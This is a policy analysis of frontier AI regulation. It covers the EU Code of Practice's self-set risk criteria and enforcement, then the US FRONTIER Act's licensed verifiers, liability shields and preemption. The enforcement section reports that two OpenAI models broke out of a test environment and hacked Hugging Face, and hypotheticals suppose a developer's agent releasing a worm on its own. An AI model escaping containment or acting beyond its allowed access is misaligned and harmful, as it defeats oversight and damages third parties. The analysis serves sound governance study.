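Under the EU's code of practice, a developer of a frontier AI model decides how much risk is acceptable, explains its decision to a regulator, and can then release the model without waiting for a response. EU authorities have approved the code, but they don't approve each developer's risk tolerance. German bank supervisors, by contrast, had to approve a bank's risk model before the bank could use it to set its own capital requirement.

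The Code is based on a binding law, the AI Act of 2024. Its Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most capable models and could seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers of these models must test them, "assess and mitigate" the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. The act presumes a model is capable enough to count if its training took more than 10^25 computational operations, a tenth of the threshold in Illinois's SB 3444. Article 55 doesn't specify how far a developer has to reduce the risk.

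Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* promise to release a model only if the systemic risks are "acceptable". Each company writes its own test for what is acceptable.

### How a developer defines acceptable risk

A signatory defines risk tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. They can also include estimates of probability. The signatory must explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and why this approach will keep the risks acceptable.

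Suppose Larkfield signs. For cyberattacks, it might define Tier 1 as models that help skilled programmers write a worm faster, Tier 2 as models that let a novice write one, and Tier 3 as models that can attack a hospital group by themselves. Larkfield might then declare a Tier 2 model acceptable only with a filter on dangerous requests, and a Tier 3 model acceptable only if its use is limited to a few vetted customers. If its best model so far is in Tier 2, Larkfield must also estimate when it will have one in Tier 3, which gives the regulator some warning.

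Larkfield could do all this without mentioning its 1% tolerance. The Code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but it allows the estimate to be a word such as "moderate" or "critical". Allowing words is sensible where nobody can justify a figure, but it makes it hard to tell whether one developer is accepting ten times as much risk as another.

Larkfield must add a safety margin, though it also chooses the margin's size. It has to allow for tests that understate what the model can do, for improvements after testing, and for criminals who get around the filter. It should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been, which would have helped with the German banks' low estimates.

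If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, Larkfield must take steps such as withholding or restricting the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment before going ahead. This is a firmer commitment than some developers now make voluntarily. The Code's rule on when to proceed makes no exception for a developer whose rivals are continuing, the situation that concerned Anthropic when it rewrote its own policy. A developer could try to write that exception into its own criteria, but it would have to explain why the resulting risk was acceptable.

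The Code also gives developers some reason to reduce risk below the level they have chosen. Its recitals, which guide how to read it, state that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art". If Larkfield had not installed its filter but every rival had installed a similar one, the regulator could ask why, even though Larkfield's risk was only 0.8%. This is closer to the nuclear industry's ALARA duty than to a fixed limit. But it would do little if all the leading developers held back together, because the state of the art depends largely on what they do.

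### Can the AI Office reject a criterion?

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers. Larkfield has to finalize its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalizing it. The Office might therefore see it only a week before release, and the Code does not require Larkfield to wait for a reply.

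Larkfield must also write a model report before release. In it, the company must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, under what conditions that justification would fail, and how it decided to proceed. It must also disclose whether anyone outside the company, including a government, influenced the decision. A developer could therefore make release conditional on a government's consent, but it could equally report that no government influenced the decision.

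The Office can still object to a criterion. It could argue that the criterion falls short of the Code because the tiers are too vague to measure, the safety margin is too small, or the justification is unconvincing. It could also argue that Larkfield followed the Code but still broke Article 55 by failing to mitigate a risk. The Code allows for the second argument, because adherence to it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the act.

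The Office would find it harder to win an objection to the risk level itself. Neither Article 55 nor the Code's rules on acceptance set a maximum probability, so a dispute over whether Larkfield should accept 1% or 0.1% would depend on how words such as "appropriate" are interpreted. Larkfield would also have written the tiers and run most of the tests. The Office would have a much stronger case if it could point to a missing safeguard that other developers already used.

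If the Commission does object, it can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and even have a model taken off the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Under Article 101, it can also fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

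If Larkfield's turnover were €5 billion, the maximum fine would be €150 million. Avoiding that fine would easily justify a $1 million filter if the company expected to be caught. The fine is well below the $360 million a year that Larkfield would save by stopping at 0.5% in the earlier example of a $100 billion disaster. But the Commission can impose a fine without waiting for an accident, so the threat can influence a developer that could never pay for the disaster.

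Under the Code, the Office does not approve Larkfield's framework by reading it and not responding. Larkfield would no doubt cite the silence in any later dispute, but *Durnell* would be a poor precedent for Larkfield, which would lack the preemption clause and approved label that Monsanto had.

Larkfield can also loosen its criteria without permission, but it must record how and why it changed the framework and send the new version to the Office within five business days. The Office can then question the reasons for the change. This is an improvement on a purely private policy, but weaker than the veto that ratification would give the Office.

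### What signing brings

Signing gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the act. Article 53, which covers documentation and copyright for general-purpose models, and Article 55 both let developers rely on a code of practice to show compliance until there is a "harmonised standard", a European technical standard requested by the Commission. A developer that met such a standard would have a "presumption of conformity", meaning the Commission would start by assuming that it complied on the points the standard covered.

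The Code does not create this presumption. Larkfield could offer its adherence as evidence, but the Commission could weigh it and still find a breach. In the American terms used earlier, following the Code is like evidence of care, while meeting a harmonised standard is like a rebuttable presumption. Both apply in cases brought by the regulator, not by a victim. In the months after the Code appeared, the Commission had not even requested a standard for these models.

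The practical benefits of signing probably matter more to developers. The European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, and to give them "increased trust". A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

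Signatories also received leniency in the first year. If they had not yet carried out all their commitments, the AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith and would not accuse them of violating the act, according to the European Commission. This leniency ended on 2 August 2026.

Signing the Code may also reduce a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount, but does not specify whether they should raise or lower it. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm summary, describes adherence as a possible mitigating factor. A company that signed the Code and then ignored it would be unlikely to receive a reduction.

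| What the developer does | Effect on whether it complies | Effect on a fine | Effect on private lawsuits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the Code | Evidence of compliance | May reduce it | None stated |
| Meets a harmonised standard | Presumption of compliance on the points covered | None stated | None stated |
| Uses another method | Developer must show that the method is adequate | No credit for commitments under the Code | None stated |

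The Code itself did need official approval, and in August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, found it adequate. Article 56 originally required the AI Office and the Board to make this judgment together, but under the current wording the Commission makes it alone, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The change appears to come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the act that the EU published on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). National governments will therefore have less say in whether a future code is judged adequate.

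Article 56 also allows the Commission to give a code "general validity" throughout the EU, but doesn't explain what that would change. General validity might require every developer, including those that refused to sign, to show compliance by reference to the Code. The Commission still describes the Code as voluntary.

### Who signed and who refused

The Code has two other chapters, on transparency and copyright, which apply to a much wider group of developers. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. About 26 companies had signed by the time the Commission first announced the signatories in August 2025. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but doing so does not release them from the act.

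xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Companies that decline to sign do not get the legal certainty that signatories do, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Meta refused to sign any of the Code. It argued that the Code would hold back innovation and that the EU was taking the wrong approach to AI, as Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed as signatories either.

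Meta's refusal to sign suggests that signing does not bring very valuable legal protection, since a company would rarely turn that down. The refusal is weak evidence about the rules on risk, however, because Meta was judging the whole Code, including the copyright chapter. xAI's choice is slightly stronger evidence. It accepted the chapter under which it defines its own acceptable risk and declined the other two, which suggests that at least one developer did not find the risk rules the hardest part to accept.

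Signing the code could have helped a developer more in Illinois than in Europe, because SB 3444 would have counted a commitment to the EU's requirements toward immunity.

### Who had access to the drafters

The idea of using a code came from the governments of France, Germany and Italy. In November 2023, they opposed putting untested rules on the most general AI models into the act and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states, had included such codes in its own version of these rules. Negotiators added them in the final closed-door talks.

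The AI Office then appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. By the Commission's count, more than 1,400 people and organizations took part, and there were over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes the discussions around the code as "heated".

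Developers had better access than anyone else. The AI Office invited them to separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. Civil society groups, academics and other companies mostly met the chairs in four plenary sessions, where few people could speak, although anyone could ask for a private meeting. All participants could send written comments. The act allows some of this inequality. Under Article 56, the AI Office may invite developers "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society and independent experts "may support the process".

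There is a good reason for consulting developers closely, since they understand the technology best and would have to carry out the commitments.

Better access doesn't prove that developers changed the Code. Proving that would require evidence that a company asked for a change and that a later draft included it. The experts' own account of the drafting will not be available for some time, because they all had to sign a declaration that forbids them to disclose details before July 2030 without the AI Office's permission.

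Some changes between drafts did help developers. The second draft was nearly twice as long as the first and introduced key performance indicators, which would have made it easier to check whether a company was keeping its commitments. The final rules on accepting risk contain no such indicators. Companies had an obvious interest in leaving them out, but the omission may have an innocent explanation. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes its main aims as a more streamlined structure, clarification, essential detail and simplification, and indicators for a fast-changing technology might have gone out of date quickly. The drafts don't establish which explanation is right.

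Splitting the Code into chapters also helped developers. The first two drafts were single documents, while the final Code has three chapters with different authors. This allowed xAI to sign only one. The split may have resulted more from divergence between the working groups than from lobbying.

Other provisions are hard to explain as a favor to industry. A signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as no less safe than a suitable reference model. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, which works as a liability shield for them, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The experts also adopted some rules over the objections of many participants, since they didn't need a consensus.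 After the final version came out, the members of the European Parliament who had led work on the act said that the drafters had preserved its core protections despite "intense lobbying".

Developers probably had the most influence because the Code was voluntary. It would have been close to useless if none of the large developers had signed it, so the drafters had to consider what those companies would accept. Signatures and official approval followed within about three weeks of publication, which suggests that the main participants had already settled most of their differences. The developers' power to refuse was limited because the Commission could have imposed common rules if the Code had failed or proved inadequate.

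By contrast, the AI Office itself wrote the template that developers use to summarize their training data, and it showed participants its early ideas only once. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to use the template, whether or not it signed the Code. An agency that wanted less industry influence could draft its risk criteria this way, but it would need enough experts to do it well.

Signatories have continued to meet the regulator since then. They set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. Such discussions could easily lead to decisions about what an "appropriate" safety margin means in practice, with no formal change to the text.

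### Why the Code does not stop lawsuits

Suppose the worm shuts down a hospital in Lyon, and a patient's family sues Larkfield in a French court. Larkfield replies that it signed the Code, followed its own criteria, and sent every document to the AI Office on time.

That reply doesn't bar the claim. Articles 53 and 55 let a developer rely on the Code to show that it meets the duties in those articles. They don't mention claims for damages or contain anything like the American clauses that stop states from adding requirements for pesticide labels or medical devices. The Code describes itself as complemented by other EU laws. If following the Code is not conclusive even when the Commission enforces the AI Act, it would be odd for a court to treat it as conclusive in a claim for damages.

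Whether the family wins would depend on the applicable liability law. A court might well treat adherence to the Code as some evidence that Larkfield had been careful. The family could answer that Larkfield had written the criteria itself and that no official had approved them. That answer would be weaker if the Commission had approved Larkfield's risk tolerance.

Larkfield's model report could help either side, because it must contain the company's detailed reasons for accepting the risk. If the report didn't mention the engineers' estimate for the cheap filter, the family could use the omission against the company. But the family might have difficulty getting the report, because the AI Office has to protect confidential information that developers send it. Illinois's SB 315 is more useful to victims here because it requires developers to publish redacted audit reports.

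The Code contains one small protection for developers. A recital states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, presumably so that fear of lawsuits doesn't discourage reports. The recital wouldn't prevent the family from using other evidence about the incident.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise these developers, but the Commission could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026. From that date it could evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

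The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before its enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The European Central Bank's review of banks' risk models involved nearly three times as many people.

An incident in July had already raised doubts about whether the Office would learn of problems in time. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Gao, Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU found out from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. OpenAI had signed the Code a year earlier, but its commitments did not prevent the incident. A single case can't establish whether the Code reduced risk overall,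 especially since many signatories had safety frameworks before they signed.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints from the public, reports from companies that build on other developers' models, and disclosures from whistleblowers. These could help it learn about a problem before the developer discloses it publicly.

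*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, reported that critics still thought enforcement was too slow and poorly funded. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Such questions could eventually lead to a dispute over whether a developer's own criteria were adequate, which would test how much control the Office really has over the level of risk.

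The European Commission has also begun to interpret the Code in more detail. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on the commitment about who within a company is responsible for managing risk. The report gives developers a detailed checklist for dividing up four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Similar guidance could also make the rules on acceptable risk more demanding without changing their wording.

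The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. If the Office updates the text, it will invite signatories to sign the new version. A developer that disliked stricter risk criteria could refuse, but it would then have to persuade the Commission that its own approach was adequate.

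## Licensed private verifiers: California's SB 813 and the federal FRONTIER Act

The EU's AI Office has to judge for itself whether a developer's risk criteria are good enough. California's SB 813 and the federal FRONTIER Act would leave much of that judgment to government-licensed private organizations. The original proposal offered developers protection from lawsuits in return for accepting this supervision. The federal bill gives that protection to the organizations that assess developers, but not to the developers themselves.

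### Supervision in exchange for a shield

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed that government authorize private bodies to supervise AI developers. Dean Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI. Developers could choose whether to join the scheme, and those that stayed out would remain under ordinary law. The law would protect a participating developer from tort claims over customers' misuse of its models if its supervisor confirmed that the developer met "a heightened standard of care".

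Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt quickly enough. Developers update their models almost weekly, so he would have oversight cover the whole company, including its research practices and the models it uses internally. He would also let several bodies compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, since nobody yet knows which approach works best.

In the original Larkfield case, where criminals used the company's model to build a worm, this protection would probably defeat the family's lawsuit. If a Larkfield agent had released the worm without anyone directing it, the suit could go ahead because no customer would have misused the model. Illinois's SB 3444 would have done roughly the reverse, protecting Larkfield when its agent acted alone but not when criminals directed the attack.

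A heightened standard answers part of the economic objection to liability shields, which do the most damage when the standard is low. But competition among supervisors could push the standard back down. The legal protection is worth the same to Larkfield whichever body grants it, so Larkfield has a reason to pick the least demanding one. Ball acknowledges the danger of a "race to the bottom" and proposes safeguards against it. For example, the government could refuse to authorize a lax supervisor, though it would need enough expertise to recognize one.

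### From Sacramento to Congress

State senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in California in 2025, and Fathom, an outside group, promoted it as the bill's sponsor. Under the bill, the state would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and a certified developer would have had a stronger defense in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage.

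A certificate would help Larkfield more if it counted as an affirmative defense than if it created only a rebuttable presumption, which the engineers' memo might overcome.

After SB 813 stalled in the legislature, Fathom backed a federal version of the idea, welcoming the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 as the most complete federal framework yet for independent verification (Fathom, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. Its five original cosponsors included Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported that the sponsors took the bill from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

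### Two outside checks

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places the heaviest duties on the largest companies. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computational operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If the company has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, it must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also retain an independent verification organization, or IVO. Suppose Larkfield is one of these companies.

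Larkfield's framework has to explain how the company identifies the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write minimum requirements for frameworks. These might force Larkfield to define its thresholds more clearly, but the bill doesn't require the under secretary to approve those thresholds. Larkfield could change its framework without permission, but would have to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

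The annual auditor checks whether Larkfield followed its framework, much as under Illinois's SB 315. The IVO has the harder job of judging whether the framework, and everything Larkfield does to monitor and reduce risk, achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer with a loose framework could therefore pass its audit and still get a bad report from its IVO.

### When benefits outweigh catastrophe

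Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers help with cyberweapons as well as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so Larkfield's worm would count if it did enough damage.

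This test is much weaker than negligence law. A negligence court asks whether each precaution was worth its cost, while the bill compares a model's total benefit with its total risk. In the original case, Larkfield faced a 0.8% yearly chance of a $1 billion attack, or $8 million of expected harm a year. If the model brought $50 million of benefits a year, the model would easily pass without the filter, even though the filter would prevent $5 million of expected harm for $1 million.

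The gap is wider for the model that could cause a $100 billion disaster. With no safety spending, the chance of disaster is 1% a year and the expected harm is $1 billion a year. A model worth $3 billion a year to the public would pass with that 1% risk, which is 50 times the 0.02% that would be best for society. A model worth slightly more than $10 billion a year would pass with a 10% yearly chance of disaster, or about a 65% chance of at least one within a decade.

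The definition therefore allows more useful models to carry more risk. This is partly defensible, because society accepts more danger from cars than from toys. But a developer can count benefits that go to its customers and shareholders, while strangers bear much of the risk. The definition also doesn't require Larkfield to take a cheap precaution once the benefits are large enough.

An IVO could try to read the definition more strictly. The mitigation must be adequate to "ensure" that benefits outweigh risk, so a careful IVO might demand a wide margin when the risk estimate is uncertain. The under secretary could also require IVOs to use demanding methods, since the bill calls for minimum requirements for their assessments. However, a successful model's benefits could be so large that even a wide margin would allow a lot of avoidable risk.

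### Commerce approves the method

An organization that wants to be an IVO must send the under secretary a plan that describes its benchmarks, metrics and methods, how it will recommend corrections, and how it will keep up with new technology. Before granting a license, the under secretary must find that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure that the models the organization assesses reach the acceptable level.

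Here the government would be approving a method rather than a risk level. Unlike a bank's risk model, the method would belong to an outside organization. That organization would gain nothing directly from a low estimate, but it might gain indirectly by keeping Larkfield as a client.

The IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to Larkfield and the under secretary at the same time. Simultaneous delivery addresses a problem that arose at Boeing, where employees acting for the government raised concerns with the company, but those concerns did not reach the regulator. Larkfield then has 14 days to tell the IVO how it has acted, or intends to act, on the recommendations. The IVO has another seven days to give its opinion of that response, which Larkfield must include in its own report to the under secretary. Larkfield must also publish a redacted copy of the IVO's assessment.

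Larkfield doesn't need the IVO's permission to release a model. It could release one shortly after an assessment, and the next regular report might not appear for nearly six months. The IVO must report sooner if it decides that new information invalidates an earlier favorable finding, and the under secretary can order an extra assessment at any time.

### Missing the acceptable level is not an offense

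A company can be fined up to $1 million a day for breaching the duties listed in Section 5 of the bill, which include retaining an IVO, giving it access to information, responding to its reports and publishing them. A company that refused to hire an IVO for a year could owe $365 million, slightly more than the $360 million a year that Larkfield would save by stopping at a 0.5% risk in the $100 billion example.

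Failing to reach the acceptable level is not on the list. Suppose the IVO concludes that Larkfield's safeguards are inadequate and recommends a $200 million program to fix them. Larkfield does everything section 5 expressly requires if it responds on time, explains that it intends to adopt only a small part of the program, and publishes the critical report.

The government could make two arguments that developers must take corrective action. The bill refers to "corrective action obligations", which suggests that its drafters thought developers would have them. It also directs the under secretary to write rules on circumstances "mandating corrective action or loss of license". But it is unclear whether those rules could bind developers or only IVOs, and breaking them is not on the list of offenses. Congress could settle the matter by adding one sentence requiring developers to make the corrections.

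| What Larkfield does | Consequence under the FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- |
| Refuses to retain an IVO or give it access | Fine of up to $1 million a day |
| Lies in its response to an assessment | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
| Breaks its own safety framework | Fine of up to $1 million a day |
| Misses the acceptable level but reports properly | No fine for missing it, but a critical public report |
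| Rejects the IVO's recommendations openly | No clear fine, but a critical opinion sent to the government |
| Violates an emergency order | Fine of up to $10 million a day, and possible prison if willful |

The arrangement in the third row gives Larkfield an awkward incentive against promising in its framework to carry out every IVO recommendation. If it made that promise, ignoring a recommendation would break the framework and expose Larkfield to a fine under section 4. Larkfield could leave the promise out unless the under secretary's minimum requirements included it.

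The government's main power over risk itself is the emergency order, which lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the secretary makes new findings. An IVO that believes a model does not meet the acceptable risk level and poses such a risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can issue an order even if an IVO has reported favorably on the model.

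This power may be broader than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material. On a literal reading, Larkfield's 0.8% risk could qualify as present even if nobody was preparing an attack. A court might well expect something more urgent, given the word "imminent". But the court could overturn a final order only if the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so the secretary would have considerable discretion.

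### Immunity for the verifier

Section 5(q) gives each licensed IVO immunity from federal and state claims over losses that result when a model it assessed causes a catastrophe. The section does not mention developers. If the hospital worm killed enough people to count as a catastrophe, the patient's family could sue Larkfield but would have almost no chance against the IVO that had called Larkfield's safeguards adequate.

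The only exception is for willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, so a company that lost only property has no claim. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the federal law that protects makers of vaccines and treatments in a public health emergency. A plaintiff has to provide clear and convincing evidence, can sue only in federal court, and can't demand documents until the IVO has had a chance to have the case dismissed. Under the bill, an IVO that followed its statutory duties and the applicable rules has not committed willful misconduct.

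There is a reasonable case for this immunity. An organization with a few hundred employees could not pay for a $100 billion disaster, and few organizations would want the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. Lawsuits also wouldn't do much to deter an IVO that couldn't pay the damages. But the threat of even $50 million in damages would give an IVO some reason to be careful, and the bill removes that threat for ordinary negligence and even recklessness. Since the bill also sets no fine for lying in reports, which it forbids, the main penalty left for an IVO is losing its license.

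The bill doesn't specify how an IVO's report affects a lawsuit against the developer, so the ordinary rule on compliance would probably apply. Larkfield could show the jury a favorable report, but the report would address whether the model's benefits outweighed its risk, not whether Larkfield should have installed the filter. An unfavorable report would help the family more, because it would show that an expert had warned Larkfield before the attack. But the family could not argue that Larkfield broke the act merely by missing the acceptable level, because the act doesn't clearly require anyone to reach it.

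### Would a negligence verdict survive?

Section 9 stops states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. It expressly preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers.

The family's main claim should survive for two reasons. First, the family alleges that Larkfield left out a filter, which concerns the model's safeguards, not disclosure, auditing or reporting. Second, negligence law applies to everyone, so it should fall within the exception for general law. In *Riegel* and *Durnell*, the Supreme Court treated the duty behind a state lawsuit as a state requirement, but the clauses in those cases had no comparable exception.

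A claim over a missing warning is less secure. Suppose the family argues that Larkfield should have told hospitals that its tests showed the model could write dangerous worms. That would be a duty to disclose test results, which falls within section 9. The family would answer that every manufacturer has a duty to warn of serious dangers, so the duty is neither new nor aimed at AI. The family's reading seems better, but a developer could dispute it because the bill doesn't expressly preserve tort claims.

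Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*, which discusses the White House's March 2026 framework and not this bill, argues that an exception for generally applicable law can offer less protection than it appears to. It says the industry tells legislators that existing law is enough, then tells courts that existing law doesn't cover AI. Chatbot developers facing suits over suicides have argued that a chatbot is a service, not a product, and that they owe no duty of care to users who seek therapy or medical advice.

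The White House framework would make this problem hard to fix. If courts accepted Larkfield's argument that a model is not a product, and a state legislature responded by declaring that it is, the new law would single out AI and might not be protected from preemption. The FRONTIER Act is less restrictive because such a law, though still aimed at AI developers, would concern liability for defective models, which is outside the three areas. The objection therefore applies mainly to claims about warnings and disclosure.

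### What a state could still demand

As worded, section 9 would probably let a state require Larkfield to keep its risk below 0.1% or install a particular filter, because neither is a rule about disclosure, auditing or reporting. But the state could not order Larkfield to publish its risk estimate or hire an outside expert to check it. A state could therefore set a public limit but would have trouble finding out whether anyone was obeying it. Nor could it require official approval before a model's release or create its own version of ratification, because the second area covers any certification or "other approval" that relates to catastrophic risk.

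Larkfield might argue that even the bare limit was invalid. It could point to another exception, which lets states regulate companies that use AI as long as the states impose no obligations on developers over "model development, training, evaluation, or release". That condition could suggest that Congress wanted states not to regulate model safety at all. The better reading is that it only limits the exception, without extending the ban, but the drafters could easily have made the clause clearer.

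The sponsors intended to displace some state laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of what the preemption clause targets. It defends the clause's scope as matching the functions that the federal act would take over. In return, state attorneys general could receive developers' reports and sue to collect the federal fines.

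Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that state laws would lose their force immediately, while the market for IVOs would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines support this. If the president signed it on 1 January 2027, the under secretary would have until the end of June to write the licensing rules. If the first IVO got its license at the end of 2027, Larkfield would have until the end of 2028 to hire one, and the first assessment might arrive in mid-2029. The federal duty to publish a safety framework would start in January 2028, a year after California lost the power to enforce its own.

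ARI also points out that the preemption has no end date. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan limited it to three years. A time limit would have given Congress a reason to check whether the IVOs were working. Without one, states would have to persuade Congress to repeal the clause.

ARI's third concern is that loose drafting could block laws about ordinary harm to patients and consumers. The incident-reporting area does seem too wide, since it covers developers' reports to a state about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without limiting these to frontier models or catastrophic risks. A state rule requiring the maker of a diagnostic AI to report dangerous misdiagnoses could be preempted. A court might read the bill's incident-reporting paragraph more narrowly, because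 its heading refers to "frontier AI" and the sponsors' summary describes the clause as limited to catastrophic risk, but adding the word "catastrophic" would be safer.

Obernolte's general answer to such criticism is that the bill protects people from catastrophic risk while giving developers "clear rules of the road", as Ripon Advance quotes him. That is a fair argument for a single set of reporting forms and a single audit, but it doesn't explain why states should give up their rules before the federal ones begin.

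### Who makes the decision to release

ARI's president, Brad Carson, also criticizes the bill for leaving AI companies to decide whether the benefits of a dangerous model justify releasing it. He credits the bill with letting the government halt deployment, but thinks the first decision shouldn't necessarily belong to companies with a strong incentive to release the model.

This is partly unfair, because the IVO makes its own judgment about benefits and risks and the government sees it. But Carson is right about who decides. The EPA weighs a pesticide's risks against its benefits before a company can sell it. Under the FRONTIER Act, Larkfield would be the first to weigh its model's risks and benefits, and could then release it. The IVO might disagree later, and the secretary could intervene if the danger seemed imminent.

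ARI also complains that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does create a confidential channel for any member of the public to report a critical safety incident, so a Larkfield engineer could presumably use it after a model escaped the company's control. But the channel doesn't cover reports that Larkfield is hiding test results from its IVO, and the bill doesn't protect whistleblowers from retaliation.

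### Choosing and paying the verifier

Larkfield chooses its IVO and presumably pays it, which is the most obvious route to capture. Only the largest developers need an IVO, and Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, describes them as a "handful of companies". An IVO with two clients would lose perhaps half its income if Larkfield left, so it would have a reason to avoid writing a harsh report even if nobody pressured it.

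The bill has stricter conflict-of-interest rules for the annual auditor than for the IVO. A developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The bill leaves the conflict rules for IVOs to the under secretary. Its text does not require Larkfield to change IVOs after a certain number of years or explain why it dismissed one. Larkfield could interview several IVOs and hire the one with the most lenient methods.

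A lenient IVO would help Larkfield less than a lenient supervisor would under Ball's proposal, because only the supervisor could protect it from lawsuits. The IVO would only spare Larkfield an embarrassing report, some extra safety spending and a possible referral to the secretary. The lack of a liability shield therefore helps keep the verifiers honest, because it makes a favorable opinion less valuable.

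The under secretary must find that an IVO is independent of the AI industry before licensing it, and must revoke the license if it loses that independence. Finding enough independent experts may be difficult, because the people who know most about testing frontier models have often worked for a developer, hope to work for one, or depend on developers for access. A strict definition of independence could leave IVOs short of experts, while a loose one would let in people with reasons to be lenient toward their former colleagues.

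The under secretary must also revoke an IVO's license if models it has verified fail to reach the acceptable level, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. An IVO therefore has a reason to report every serious weakness it finds. IVOs might also write long lists of minor recommendations to protect their licenses, but that is probably better than leaving weaknesses unreported. The larger problem is that the developer can reject the recommendations without a clear penalty. If Larkfield did so, the IVO would keep its license, Larkfield would avoid a fine, and the risk would remain.

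The revocation rule also depends on someone noticing a failure. A $100 billion disaster would expose a bad assessment, but too late. To catch one earlier, the under secretary would have to repeat the work, perhaps by ordering a second IVO to assess the same model, which the bill allows. Regular second assessments would make it harder for developers to shop for leniency, because they would reveal when an IVO's methods were much weaker than everyone else's.

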